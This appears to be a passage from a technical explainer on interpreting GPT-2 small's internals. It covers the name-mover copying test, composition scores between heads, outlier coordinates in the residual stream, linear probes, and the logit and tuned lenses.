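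These tables leave out much more in GPT-2 small than in a one-layer model. They are most complete in layer 0, where the heads read the embeddings directly, though even there they omit the position vectors. By layer 9, the residual stream at " Mary" contains the outputs of 108 heads and nine MLPs as well as the original embedding, and the table covers only the embedding's contribution.

### The copying test for the name movers

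Wang and colleagues used a variant of the OV table on heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the "name movers" that bring the right name to the end of an IOI sentence. They wanted to know whether these heads copy any name they attend to. The test has four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 small on a sentence and take the stream at a name's position just after the first MLP.
2. Multiply that vector by the head's OV matrix, which gives what the head would write if all its attention went to that name.
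3. Apply the final LayerNorm and the unembedding to get a logit for every token.
4. Check whether the name is among the five tokens with the highest logits.

Across 1,000 samples, all three name movers put the name in the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for the average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of the name they attend to. When the sign of the OV matrix was reversed, they scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) repeated the original test and got 100% for head 9.9. The heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name scored 0%, so a head can be important to the task and still fail the test.

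Step 1 requires running the start of the model, so the test is not purely an analysis of weights. It also gives the head an unusual input, because a head in layer 9 normally reads a vector that nine layers have changed. The test shows that the name movers can copy names, but whether they attend to the right name in a given sentence depends on their QK matrices and the rest of the model.

Wang and colleagues could have started from the plain embedding, but GPT-2 small also uses that vector to score the name as an output. The first MLP can give later layers a separate representation of the input. Only one attention layer comes before it, so the residual stream still consists largely of the current token's own embedding, and the MLP's output depends largely on that token. Researchers therefore often treat this MLP as a second embedding step that computes a vector for each token instead of looking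 it up in a stored table.

The bigram subnetworks described earlier, whose parameters are mostly in the first MLP, fit this account. In an early experiment that also fits, Wang and colleagues knocked out one MLP at a time and found that only the loss of the first seriously harmed performance on IOI. Neither result proves the account, since the first MLP could be essential for some other reason. The later MLPs also matter, because the model could no longer do the task when the researchers knocked them all out together.

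### MLP weights as lists of tokens

An MLP isn't a matrix product, because of its GELU curve, but its output has a simple form. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as a weighted sum of fixed vectors. In GPT-2 small, with the bias included, this is

MLP(v) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n₃₀₇₂w₃₀₇₂ + b₂

Each n is one neuron's activation, which depends on the text, and each w is that neuron's row of output weights, which is the same for every text. Multiplying w by the unembedding gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Sorting these scores gives a list of the tokens that the neuron promotes when it is active, with one list for each of the model's 36,864 neurons. GELU's output never falls below about −0.17, so a neuron can strongly promote the tokens at the top of its list but can only slightly suppress them.

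Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, interpreted these vectors as promoting concepts and found that the concepts often, but not always, made sense to people. However, a person who looks for a theme in a list of words may find one that has nothing to do with how the model uses the vector. Stronger evidence for the interpretations is that Geva and colleagues used their findings to control a GPT-2 model's predictions and reduced the toxicity of its text by almost 50%.

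Dar and colleagues extended this approach from MLP outputs to other weight matrices, including those of attention heads, by expressing them in terms of token embeddings. Comparing a neuron's input weights with the embeddings also shows which tokens would activate it.

Ignoring LayerNorm, a list of the words a neuron favours fully describes its effect on the logits only if the neuron is in the last layer. A vector written in layer 3 also passes through eight more layers, and later components may use it in ways unrelated to those words. Elhage and colleagues found neurons much harder to explain than attention heads. The main exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

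### How heads in different layers combine

The stream is a sum, so we can also multiply the weights of two heads to see whether the later one can use what the earlier one writes. The earlier head adds W_OV u to the stream, where u is the attention-weighted average of the vectors it read. The later head can use this term to compute its queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call query, key and value composition.

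| Type | Product of weights (later × earlier) | What the earlier head affects | Example in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query composition | W_QKᵀ W_OV | What the later head looks for | 8.6, which steers attention away from the repeated name, and name mover 9.9 |
| Key composition | W_QK W_OV | Which positions match | 4.11, which attends to the previous token, and induction head 5.5 |
| Value composition | W_OV W_OV | What the later head moves | 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, and 7.9, which steers name movers |

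Induction heads, the best-known case of key composition, continue repeated sequences. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once and the text reaches "Harry" again, an induction head predicts "Potter". A previous-token head first writes "Harry" into the stream at the position of "Potter". The induction head uses this information in its key, so the second "Harry" matches the position of "Potter", and the head copies the token there.

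In value composition, two heads behave like one "virtual" head whose attention pattern and OV matrix are each the product of the two heads' own. Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads contributed little in a two-layer model but suspected that they matter more in larger ones.

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, each with three possible kinds of composition, so researchers need a way to rank them. Elhage and colleagues proposed the composition score:

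C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the matrix the earlier head writes with, and R is the matrix the later head reads with. The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 if the later head cannot read anything the earlier one writes. It reaches 1 only if each matrix has a single direction and the two directions coincide. For randomly oriented matrices in a 768-dimensional stream, it is typically about 0.036.

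Errors in such a calculation can go unnoticed. Elhage and colleagues later reported that a bug in their matrix library had affected the composition diagram in their paper. The corrected diagram still showed the link between the previous-token head and the induction heads, but it showed more composition than the original. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

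LayerNorm makes all these products approximate, because the σ it divides by differs between positions. A QK score is divided by both the query's σ and the key's σ, so a position with a small σ can receive more attention than the weights alone suggest. The copying test is less affected, because dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change which five are highest.

The composition score also misses every route through an MLP. Head 3.0 can affect head 7.9 by changing the inputs to the MLPs in layers 3 to 6, but no product of matrices captures this effect because the GELU in each MLP is nonlinear. Wang and colleagues included routes through MLPs when they measured the effect of one head on another by intervention. A low composition score is therefore compatible with a strong effect measured by intervention.

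### Low-rank channels between heads

Merullo and colleagues computed the composition score for pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had already shown to interact. These pairs didn't reliably score higher than random ones. One possible reason is that a head can have many functions, and only a small part of its OV matrix may matter to a given later head.

The singular value decomposition rewrites a head's matrix as a sum of 64 simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Scoring each piece separately made the known connections much clearer. One piece of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average with name mover 9.9, and each of the other steering heads also had one dominant piece. Head 3.0 connected to the steering heads through two pieces. But the method found no such outlier for key composition between heads 4.11 and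 5.5, so not every connection runs through one or two directions.

To check whether these channels mattered, the researchers deleted pieces of the weights and ran the edited model on IOI sentences. They measured how much more head 9.9 attended to the right name than to the first mention of the wrong one. Deleting the top piece of one steering head generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14%, though deleting head 7.3's had little effect. When they kept only the top piece of each steering head and removed the other 63, the average difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept each head's largest piece, regardless of its composition score, it fell to 0.04. The pieces chosen by composition score therefore carried much of the signal, but not all of it.

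The channel carried a name's position rather than the name itself. Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of its channel direction. Multiples of one sign shifted head 9.9's attention away from the first name, and those of the other sign shifted it away from the second, whatever the names were. Random heads and other pieces didn't have this effect. Swapping the channels' contents between paired sentences removed 97.5% of the logit difference between the names, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases.

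The same channels affect a task in which the model reads a list of objects, then a second list with one object missing, and has to name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues set three channel values according to the position of the right answer. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. This supports the claim that the channels help select items from a list, but it isn't a practical fix because the experimenters had to know the answer's position in advance.

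These experiments all began with heads whose roles were known. To test the weights alone, Merullo and colleagues also searched for heads whose roles weren't known and found that head 8.3 had the strongest connection to 9.9. Head 8.3 tended to attend to words that could plausibly come next. For example, it attended to "pork" much more from "eating" than from "drinking". Adding its channel direction to the stream slightly increased 9.9's attention to the same words on average, but the results varied a lot between examples. The search did find a head worth investigating, but the evidence for its proposed role remained weak.

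### A map of the whole model

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, August 2026) extended the composition score from pairs of heads to the entire model. (This Wang is not the first author of the IOI paper.) The map scores every possible connection between heads, individual neurons, the embeddings and the unembedding. GPT-2 small has about 630 million such connections, and scoring them all takes 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

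Wang compared each score with the distribution expected if the two components were randomly oriented. Few connections between heads scored close to chance. For key composition, 55% of pairs scored more than two standard deviations above chance and 34% more than two below. A score that far below chance means that the later head reads from directions the earlier head mostly does not write to. Query composition was similar, at 61% above and 27% below. Value composition showed the reverse, at 25% above and 65% below. Wang has no explanation for this difference. At random initialisation, only 2 to 3% of pairs fell outside two standard deviations on either side, so training produces the pattern.

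So many pairs score above chance that a high score alone isn't enough to identify a connection. Wang compared each pair with others of the same type and the same distance between layers, and kept those that stood out, at an estimated false discovery rate of 5%. This left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between heads. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's induction heads and two of its three name movers.

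The map also ranked 4.11 as the strongest key-composition writer into every induction head, although Merullo and colleagues had found no dominant piece in its connection to 5.5. Both findings could hold if the connection is spread over many directions, since the total score would then be high without a dominant piece.

To test the 30-head community, Wang intervened on the model as it processed 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. An intact model predicts the second half much better than the first because it can copy. Fixing the outputs of the community's heads at their average values removed 94.7% of this advantage, while doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads from each layer removed a median of 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so the community found from the weights includes other heads that contribute to copying. This is good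 evidence for the community as a whole, but it doesn't test the individual connections. Confirming the link from head 4.11 to an induction head, for example, would take an experiment that blocks only that route.

Wang also combined the scores of all heads to find directions that many of them share, and selected the two most closely associated with position. Removing those two directions from GPT-2 small's stream at every layer eliminated 92.3% of the copying advantage, compared with 0.2% for two random directions. It also raised loss on ordinary text by 1.6, which means the probability the model typically gave to the correct next token fell to about a fifth of its previous value.

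The map also shows that heads and neurons in every layer read the original embedding's directions more than chance would predict, and among neurons the tendency grows with depth. This suggests that later layers don't rely only on the first MLP's output as their representation of the input, since they would then have little use for the original embedding. The first MLP could still act as a second embedding step, though. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so late neurons aligned with it may be reading the prediction that earlier layers have begun to form.

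The weights can also connect individual neurons. Of 620 million pairs of neurons in different layers of GPT-2 small, 140,927 have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.2 between the direction one neuron writes and the direction the other reads. Chance would produce about 14. On ordinary text, the activations of strongly connected pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs. Correlation can't show that one neuron drives the other, since both may respond to the same words, and Wang describes the map's neuron-level structure as largely untested.

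## How the vectors change from layer to layer

To see what the residual stream looks like on real text, researchers have to run GPT-2 small, because the weights alone don't show it. They save the thirteen snapshots x₀ to x₁₂ at each position, and can then compare the vectors' directions and lengths or train probes on them.

### How context changes a word's vector

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

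cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In 768 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically within a few hundredths of 0.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) used this measure to compare the 12-layer GPT-2 with BERT and ELMo, an older model that uses a recurrent network instead of attention. The test sentences repeated many words in different contexts. A word's self-similarity at a given layer is the average cosine between its vectors in each pair of contexts. If a layer's vectors did not depend on context, every word's self-similarity would be 1.

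A high score can mislead, though, because the vectors of all words may crowd into a narrow cone, a property known as anisotropy. Suppose a word has a self-similarity of 0.95. If unrelated words average 0, context has hardly changed the word's vector. If unrelated words average 0.99, the word's own occurrences are less alike than two words picked at random. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted a baseline for each layer:

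adjusted self-similarity = self-similarity − average cosine of random words

In GPT-2 the baseline was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to nearly 1 in the last layer. After the correction, self-similarity fell with depth in GPT-2, BERT and ELMo, and was lowest in GPT-2. By GPT-2's last layer it was close to 0, so the vectors for two occurrences of a word were barely more alike than those for two unrelated words. The adjusted similarity between words in the same sentence was also near 0 in most layers of GPT-2, but above 0.20 in almost every layer of BERT and ELMo.

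The vectors for words such as "the" and "of" varied the most, although these words have few distinct meanings. Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of a word's contexts affects how much its vectors vary more than its number of senses does. On average, a single fixed vector could explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors at any layer, again after correcting for anisotropy.

Later work found that the measure behind these figures was flawed. If the figures were right, GPT-2 small would have lost nearly all trace of the current word by the time it predicts the next one.

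### Three coordinates out of 768

A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so it is possible to check which coordinates produce a high score. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. For GPT-2 small they found:

| Snapshot | Average cosine of random tokens | Share from the top three coordinates | Variation explained without those three |
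|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 0.48 | 16% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 64% | 89% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 72% | 78% |
| 8 | 0.46 | 67% | 80% |
| 11 | 0.64 | 81% | 35% |
| 12 (final) | 0.89 | 97% | 23% |

The last column shows how well cosines computed from the other 765 coordinates predict the full cosines. In the final snapshot, those partial cosines explain only 23% of the variation, so three coordinates largely determine which tokens count as similar.

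Ethayarajh's correction removes the average similarity that these coordinates create but leaves the variation they cause, so it doesn't solve this problem. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the analysis without the five most dominant coordinates. The average cosine similarity between random tokens never exceeded 0.25 in any layer of any model they tested, and self-similarity stayed high throughout. GPT-2's later layers therefore keep much more information about the current word than the 2019 figures suggested.

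The last two rows of the table are also not quite comparable. Both studies used Hugging Face's software, which saves GPT-2's final snapshot after the last LayerNorm. That step multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, so it may account for part of the jump between snapshots 11 and 12.

When Timkey and van Schijndel set these coordinates to zero at the end of the network, GPT-2's predicted probabilities hardly changed. Cosine similarity can therefore depend mostly on coordinates that have almost no effect on the model's output.

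The outliers also weaken the argument that the residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary. If training affected all coordinates alike, a large direction would probably be spread over many of them. In GPT-2 it is concentrated in a few, often the same ones from layer to layer, because each layer adds to what is already there. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) also reports that individual coordinates of the residual stream are strongly continuous across layers.

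A simple remedy is to standardise the vectors by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought GPT-2's word similarities closer to human ratings at every layer, and the later layers then matched those ratings about as well as the middle ones. Subtracting the mean alone didn't help in GPT-2's final layer, because the outlying coordinates there are both large and highly variable.

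Using straight-line distance instead of cosine doesn't help either. In snapshot 9 of GPT-2 small, distances computed without the most variable coordinate still explain 99% of the variation in the full distances, but distances computed without the three most variable coordinates explain only 0.2%. This is probably because these coordinates become large together on the same few tokens, so any one of them can substitute for the others.

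### The unusual first position

The first token in a text is the most unusual. It can attend only to itself, so the vector at its position depends only on that token. But the token has little effect on the vector's direction in layers 2 to 11, where Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine above 0.99 between first-position vectors from different texts. In the sentence about Mary and John, the vector at "When" would point in almost the same direction if the sentence began with another word.

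Vectors at the first position can also be extremely long. In GPT-2 XL, their length rises sharply in the early layers, stays far above that of other vectors and drops near the end. An average over all positions can therefore reflect mostly the first one.

Many researchers place GPT-2's end-of-document marker before the prompt. *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, a blog post about the model's position vectors, says this matches how the model was trained. It also puts the marker, rather than a word from the prompt, in the unusual first position. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that, during retraining, penalizing the gap between the first position's standard deviation and that of the others made the training loss noticeably smoother.

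### Longer vectors in later layers

The vectors at other positions also grow with depth, though less abruptly. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the 768 numbers in a vector rises from about 2 after layer 0 to almost 16 after layer 11. Length is proportional to standard deviation once the mean is removed, so the vectors become about eight times as long. The growth is faster than exponential, as it is in DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2.

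The vectors grow more regularly in GPT-2 XL. According to measurements published in 2023, they lengthen by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, becoming nearly five times as long.

This growth shrinks the output of early components relative to the stream. Suppose an MLP in layer 0 writes a vector of length 5 into a stream of length 100. If the stream grows by 5% per layer, its length after 30 more layers is 432, and the early vector's relative size has fallen from 5% to 1.2%. After LayerNorm, a later component receives the early vector at this reduced size. In GPT-2 small, whatever layer 0 writes reaches the final LayerNorm at about an eighth of its original relative size, unless later layers reinforce it.

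Early heads can still influence the next few layers, because those layers read the heads' output before it has shrunk much. The token embedding shrinks in the same way, which may be one reason the stream soon stops resembling the input token under the logit lens.

One proposal, offered as a guess, is that training produces this growth because LayerNorm makes it hard to delete information. A layer would have to write the exact negative of the old vector, but it has no direct measure of the stream's original size. Writing new information at a larger scale is easier, since it outweighs the old without removing it. The drop at GPT-2 XL's first position fits this proposal, because that vector is highly predictable and a layer could learn in advance how much to subtract. Growth isn't inevitable, since the vectors in some of EleutherAI's models shrink in later layers.

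At least part of the growth is built into the weights. In GPT-2 XL, the OV matrices grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When the researchers fed each MLP random vectors of a fixed size, the outputs still grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 30 and 43. This test was somewhat artificial, since random vectors activated about four times as many neurons as real ones did. None of the MLP weight matrices grows at this rate on its own, but the share of active neurons rises between layers 5 and 20, which could explain part of the increase.

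### How GPT-2 stores position

The position vectors of GPT-2 small form a helix when plotted along their three main directions. This shape is a result of training, since nothing in GPT-2's architecture requires neighbouring positions to have similar vectors.

Moving ten places along a helix involves the same rotation and shift from any starting point, so a single QK matrix could in principle make a head attend ten tokens back from any position. A straight line would also have this property, but 1,024 evenly spaced points on a line would include some very long vectors, and LayerNorm would then rescale the stream differently at different positions.

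Gibson (2025) measured the lengths of the position vectors in three sizes of GPT-2 and found that they vary only moderately after the first 100 positions. Gibson suggested that this stability helps the model limit the effects of LayerNorm. The position vectors also occupy a small set of dimensions roughly perpendicular to the token embeddings, so an attention head can use a token's position with little interference from its identity.

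The helix doesn't prove that the model counts positions exactly. A previous-token head could compute the previous position from the current one and attend there, but GPT-2 small doesn't seem to work this way. Not all models with learned positions develop the same shape. Among Meta's OPT models, the position vectors of the 350-million-parameter version show periodic similarities like GPT-2's, but those of the 125-million-parameter version do not.

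The position vector remains in the stream to the end, although its relative size shrinks as the stream grows. The first position is easy to recognise in nearly every layer because of its outlying coordinates, but the others are harder to recognise. One approach is to average a layer's vectors at the same position over many texts, which cancels most of what depends on the words. In GPT-2 these averages still trace a smooth curve in later layers, often a spiral. The curve shows that position affects the average vector, but not that one could tell position 412 from position 415 in a single text.

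### What a linear probe can recover

A linear probe tests for a chosen property in the model's vectors. Researchers label a set of words, for example as singular or plural, and record the vectors for those words at one layer. They fit a matrix that turns each vector into a score for every label, then check how often the correct label scores highest for words not used in the fitting. Repeating this at each layer shows where the property is easiest to read from the vectors.

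In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied this method to 25 models, including GPT-2 small. One probe predicted which of eight inflections a word had, such as plural or past tense. Another predicted its lexeme, the dictionary form shared by "walk" and "walked". The dataset contained 7,848 lexemes.

A probe can score well by memorising which label goes with which word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this by training an identical probe on random labels, giving every occurrence of a word the same label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones, called the control accuracy. The table below gives the results for GPT-2 small, with the control accuracies calculated from the published selectivities.

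| Depth | Inflection | Inflection control | Lexeme | Lexeme control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 59% | 84% | 74% |
| 25% | 95% | 37% | 74% | 57% |
| 50% | 97% | 43% | 67% | 52% |
| 75% | 96% | 40% | 62% | 48% |
| 100% | 91% | 36% | 53% | 41% |

The probe can easily read inflection at every layer, and it does much better on inflection than on random labels. The lexeme becomes harder to read in later layers, but the probe still identifies it 53% of the time at the last layer, far more often than it could if the model had discarded the current word. This supports Timkey and van Schijndel's correction of the 2019 result, although they found less fading than the probe does. The probe is the harder test, because two occurrences of "walk" can remain more alike than random words even when a probe can no longer pick "walk" out of thousands of candidates.

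GPT-2's tokenizer may also lower the lexeme scores. It splits 42% of the test words into several tokens, and Li and Subramani used only the last token's vector. In the earliest layers, that vector contains little information about the word's other tokens.

The control has its own weakness, because its score depends on the vectors as well as the probe. For inflection, selectivity rises from 35 to 58 points over the first quarter of the network, while accuracy rises by only one point. Nearly all of the gain comes from a lower score on random labels, presumably because individual words have become harder to tell apart. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection in general terms. Hewitt and Liang's method assumes that the control score reflects only the probe's ability to memorise, but in the paper's experiments, control accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the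 trained one.

Outlying coordinates distort probe results less easily than they distort cosine similarity. Halfway through GPT-2 small, one direction accounts for at least 90% of the variance in the vectors, while in the first layer it takes 402 directions to account for that much. The probe's accuracy on inflection still peaks halfway through, at 97%. The probe can give little weight to the dominant direction and use the much smaller differences in the others.

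The main objection to probes is that they can find information the model never uses. Li and Subramani acknowledge that their probes detect correlations, not causes. They also tried altering the vectors, for instance by adding the average difference between past-tense and "-ing" forms to the vector for "jumped". In most models this changed the probe's predicted inflection almost every time, but the experiment didn't test whether the model itself would write a different word.

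## Decoding intermediate layers into words

A probe needs labelled examples and can find only the property the labels describe. The logit lens avoids both limits by applying GPT-2's own final LayerNorm and unembedding to the vector from an earlier layer.

### The logit lens as a formula and a procedure

Let xₗ be the residual stream at some position just before layer l. The lens computes

pₗ = softmax(E · LN(xₗ))

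where LN is the final LayerNorm and E is GPT-2's shared embedding and unembedding matrix. The result is a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens, and for x₁₂ it is GPT-2 small's actual prediction. The true final vector is xₗ plus everything that the remaining layers add. The logit lens sets all of those additions to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

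In practice, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and save the stream at every position, before the first layer and after each layer.
2. Apply the final LayerNorm to each saved vector. (Hugging Face's software has already done this to the last one.)
3. Multiply by E to get a logit for every token, and convert the logits to probabilities.
4. Write the most probable token into a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each position.

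For the fourteen-token sentence about Mary and John, GPT-2 small yields a grid of 13 × 14 = 182 guesses.

### Guesses that sharpen with depth

nostalgebraist's 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, uses a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as its main example. The plots come from the 48-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, not from GPT-2 small.

In the earliest layers, the top guesses were sometimes nonsense. They then became words of roughly the right type and usually improved from there. After "GPT-3, an aut", the top guess was "oreceptor" before it became "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". After "model with 175", the top guess changed from "million" to a comma, although the text continued with "billion". The guesses converge on the model's final prediction, whether or not it is correct. By the middle layers, that prediction was usually near the top of the ranking, even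 where another token was still first.

Some predictions appeared only in much later layers. One test text described what people sometimes mean by "plasma" and then continued "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 XL correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, since the preceding words were an exact repetition and a simple copying rule would have produced the right word. In a text that repeated itself over and over, the readout reflected the repetition only in the upper half of the network.

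Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, applied the lens to the 12-layer GPT-2. The model had to answer questions using three or five documents, only one of which contained the answer. Kongmanee recorded the layer at which the correct token first ranked highest and the layer from which it stayed there. The correct token typically emerged in the middle or later layers. The gap between these two layers was smaller on average when the relevant document came first or last, and the model was more accurate in those cases.

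Kongmanee concluded from these preliminary results that the model needs more refinement when the answer is in the middle of a long text. But the top token could also change several times because two candidates have almost equal logits, so that small, unrelated additions to the residual stream are enough to reorder them.

### What happens to the input token

Because of the shared matrix, the lens applied before the first layer mostly returns the input token. In GPT-2 XL, the input token largely disappeared from the readout after the first layer. nostalgebraist had expected the readout to resemble the input for several layers and then shift gradually towards the output.

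The post measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

The sum runs over all tokens t. By this measure, the distribution after the first layer was already closer to the final output, 47 layers later, than to the input. nostalgebraist described the input as making one sudden jump and then moving smoothly to the prediction.

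A reader, Gurkenglas, objected that KL divergence is not a distance, and nostalgebraist added a correction. KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. If p gives two tokens 90% and 10% while q gives them 50% each, D(p‖q) is 0.53 bits but D(q‖p) is 0.74. KL divergence also breaks the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour, so its values can't show how far a vector has moved along a path.

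When nostalgebraist measured divergence from the input instead of the output, the quick change after the first layer was still there but far smaller. The input token often stayed among the top few hundred or few thousand of the 50,257 candidates, fairly high for a token the model isn't about to predict. How well a token kept its rank depended on context, and three commas in the same passage had quite different trajectories. The first "plasma" kept its rank strikingly well, which might have let the model copy it later. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens, but noted that the first "G" and "PT" of "GPT" were not well preserved.

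A vector may still encode a token that has dropped out of the readout. In GPT-2 small, Li and Subramani's probes could often identify the current word at the last layer. The information no longer lies along the direction that would make the model predict the same word again.

In some models, the input token remains visible in the readout. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small.

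### Why the lens works on GPT-2 and can fail elsewhere

Training does not require intermediate vectors to produce meaningful words when the final unembedding is applied to them. nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same predictions. The logit lens would then produce gibberish, even though no information had been lost.

Two things could together explain why GPT-2 uses similar coordinates throughout and changes its guesses gradually. First, each block adds its output to the residual stream, so a block that adds nothing leaves the vector in the same coordinates. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. If ten layers each contribute a change of 0.1 instead of one layer contributing 1, the sum of squares falls from 1 to 0.1.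 As nostalgebraist acknowledged, neither explains the abrupt change after the first layer.

The lens fails on some other models, even though they also have residual connections. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In 2021, nostalgebraist tried a variant that keeps the model's last layer and skips only the ones before it, which partly helped.

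Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for such failures. First, later layers may add roughly the same vector to every text. The lens leaves this vector out, but the unembedding would be adapted to inputs that include it. Second, the coordinates drift between layers. The farther apart two layers are, the less similar the pattern of variation among their vectors, and a few coordinates with very high variance may be present in some layers and absent in others. GPT-2 small has such coordinates, so its readouts may be distorted even though they look sensible.

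A sensible readout is also incomplete. In *PatchLens*, a browser tool that combines the lens with activation patching, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never appear as one.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects for both problems by changing the vector before decoding it:

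TunedLensₗ(xₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗxₗ + bₗ)

The matrix Aₗ converts the coordinates of layer l into those of the last layer, and the vector bₗ supplies the constant that later layers would have added. Together they form an affine map. In GPT-2 small, each map has 768 × 768 + 768 = 590,592 parameters, or about 7.1 million for twelve layers. Training a separate unembedding for each layer would take 38.6 million parameters per layer. Belrose and colleagues report that separate unembeddings also need more training and often give worse predictions.

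The language model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts only Aₗ and bₗ, to minimise the average of

D(final prediction ‖ TunedLensₗ(xₗ))

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the actual next word. If the model wrongly expects a comma after "175", the lens should learn to predict the comma too. Its maps start as the identity, so before training it is the same as the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. For GPT-2, Belrose and colleagues used text from the Pile, EleutherAI's public dataset.

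"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" first tests for bias. For each token, it compares the lens's average probability over a large sample of text with the average of the model's final predictions. Suppose the lens at layer 6 gives "the" 10% on average, while the model gives it 4%. One could then predict, without looking at the text, that later layers will usually lower the probability of "the", so the change can't be a response to new evidence. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers, and the tuned lens had far less. By comparison, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ from those of the much larger Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits on this measure.

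The second test was perplexity, which measures how badly the readout predicts the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens in all the model families tested, including GPT-2, although Belrose and colleagues give the GPT-2 results only as curves.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tests whether the directions that matter most to the tuned lens also matter to the model. The first experiment removed each direction from the model's residual stream by setting it to its average value. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's importance to the lens and its importance to the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction mattered greatly to the lens but little to the model. The second experiment, on Pythia 160M, replaced the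 values along the ten most important directions with values from another text. The resulting changes in the tuned lens's readout matched the changes in the model's output somewhat better than changes in the logit lens's readout did.

Neither experiment used GPT-2, but a smaller one did, with discouraging results. Belrose and colleagues used the lenses to find MLP neurons that promote toxic words, then switched those neurons off. This made the text from OPT-125M less toxic, and toxicity fell more when the neurons were found with the tuned lens. In GPT-2 medium, toxicity didn't fall significantly. Geva and colleagues had reduced toxicity by strengthening harmless neurons instead, so the two results don't directly conflict.

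### Predicting from information the model has not yet used

FAR and EleutherAI's software page, *Tuned Lens*, describes the method's readout as the best prediction possible from the stream at a given layer. This may differ from the prediction the model has formed by then. Suppose the stream after layer 4 records that a text is in French, but the model doesn't use this to choose a French word until layer 9. A map trained on layer 4 could learn that such vectors usually lead to French words and raise the probability of those words. The readout would then show French words five layers before the model begins to make them more likely.

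Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that this happens in practice. They compared lenses on prompts where Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to work out an intermediate concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer. In one prompt, the model has to work out "Mars" to reach the answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network. The logit lens gave unreadable fragments up to about 58%, then showed both "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens did include such intermediate concepts at some layers, but they ranked below its predictions of the answer.

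They also found that in the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant bₗ. Because bₗ is the same for every text, the improvement from it provides no information about how the model has processed a particular sentence.

Belrose and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that because the lens is trained on the model's output instead of correct answers, its training doesn't reward extracting more than the model has learned. The lens could still extract knowledge that the model has learned but not yet used. The correlation of 0.89 also leaves this possibility open, because it shows that the model depends on the same directions at some point after layer 18, but not what the model had done with them by that layer.

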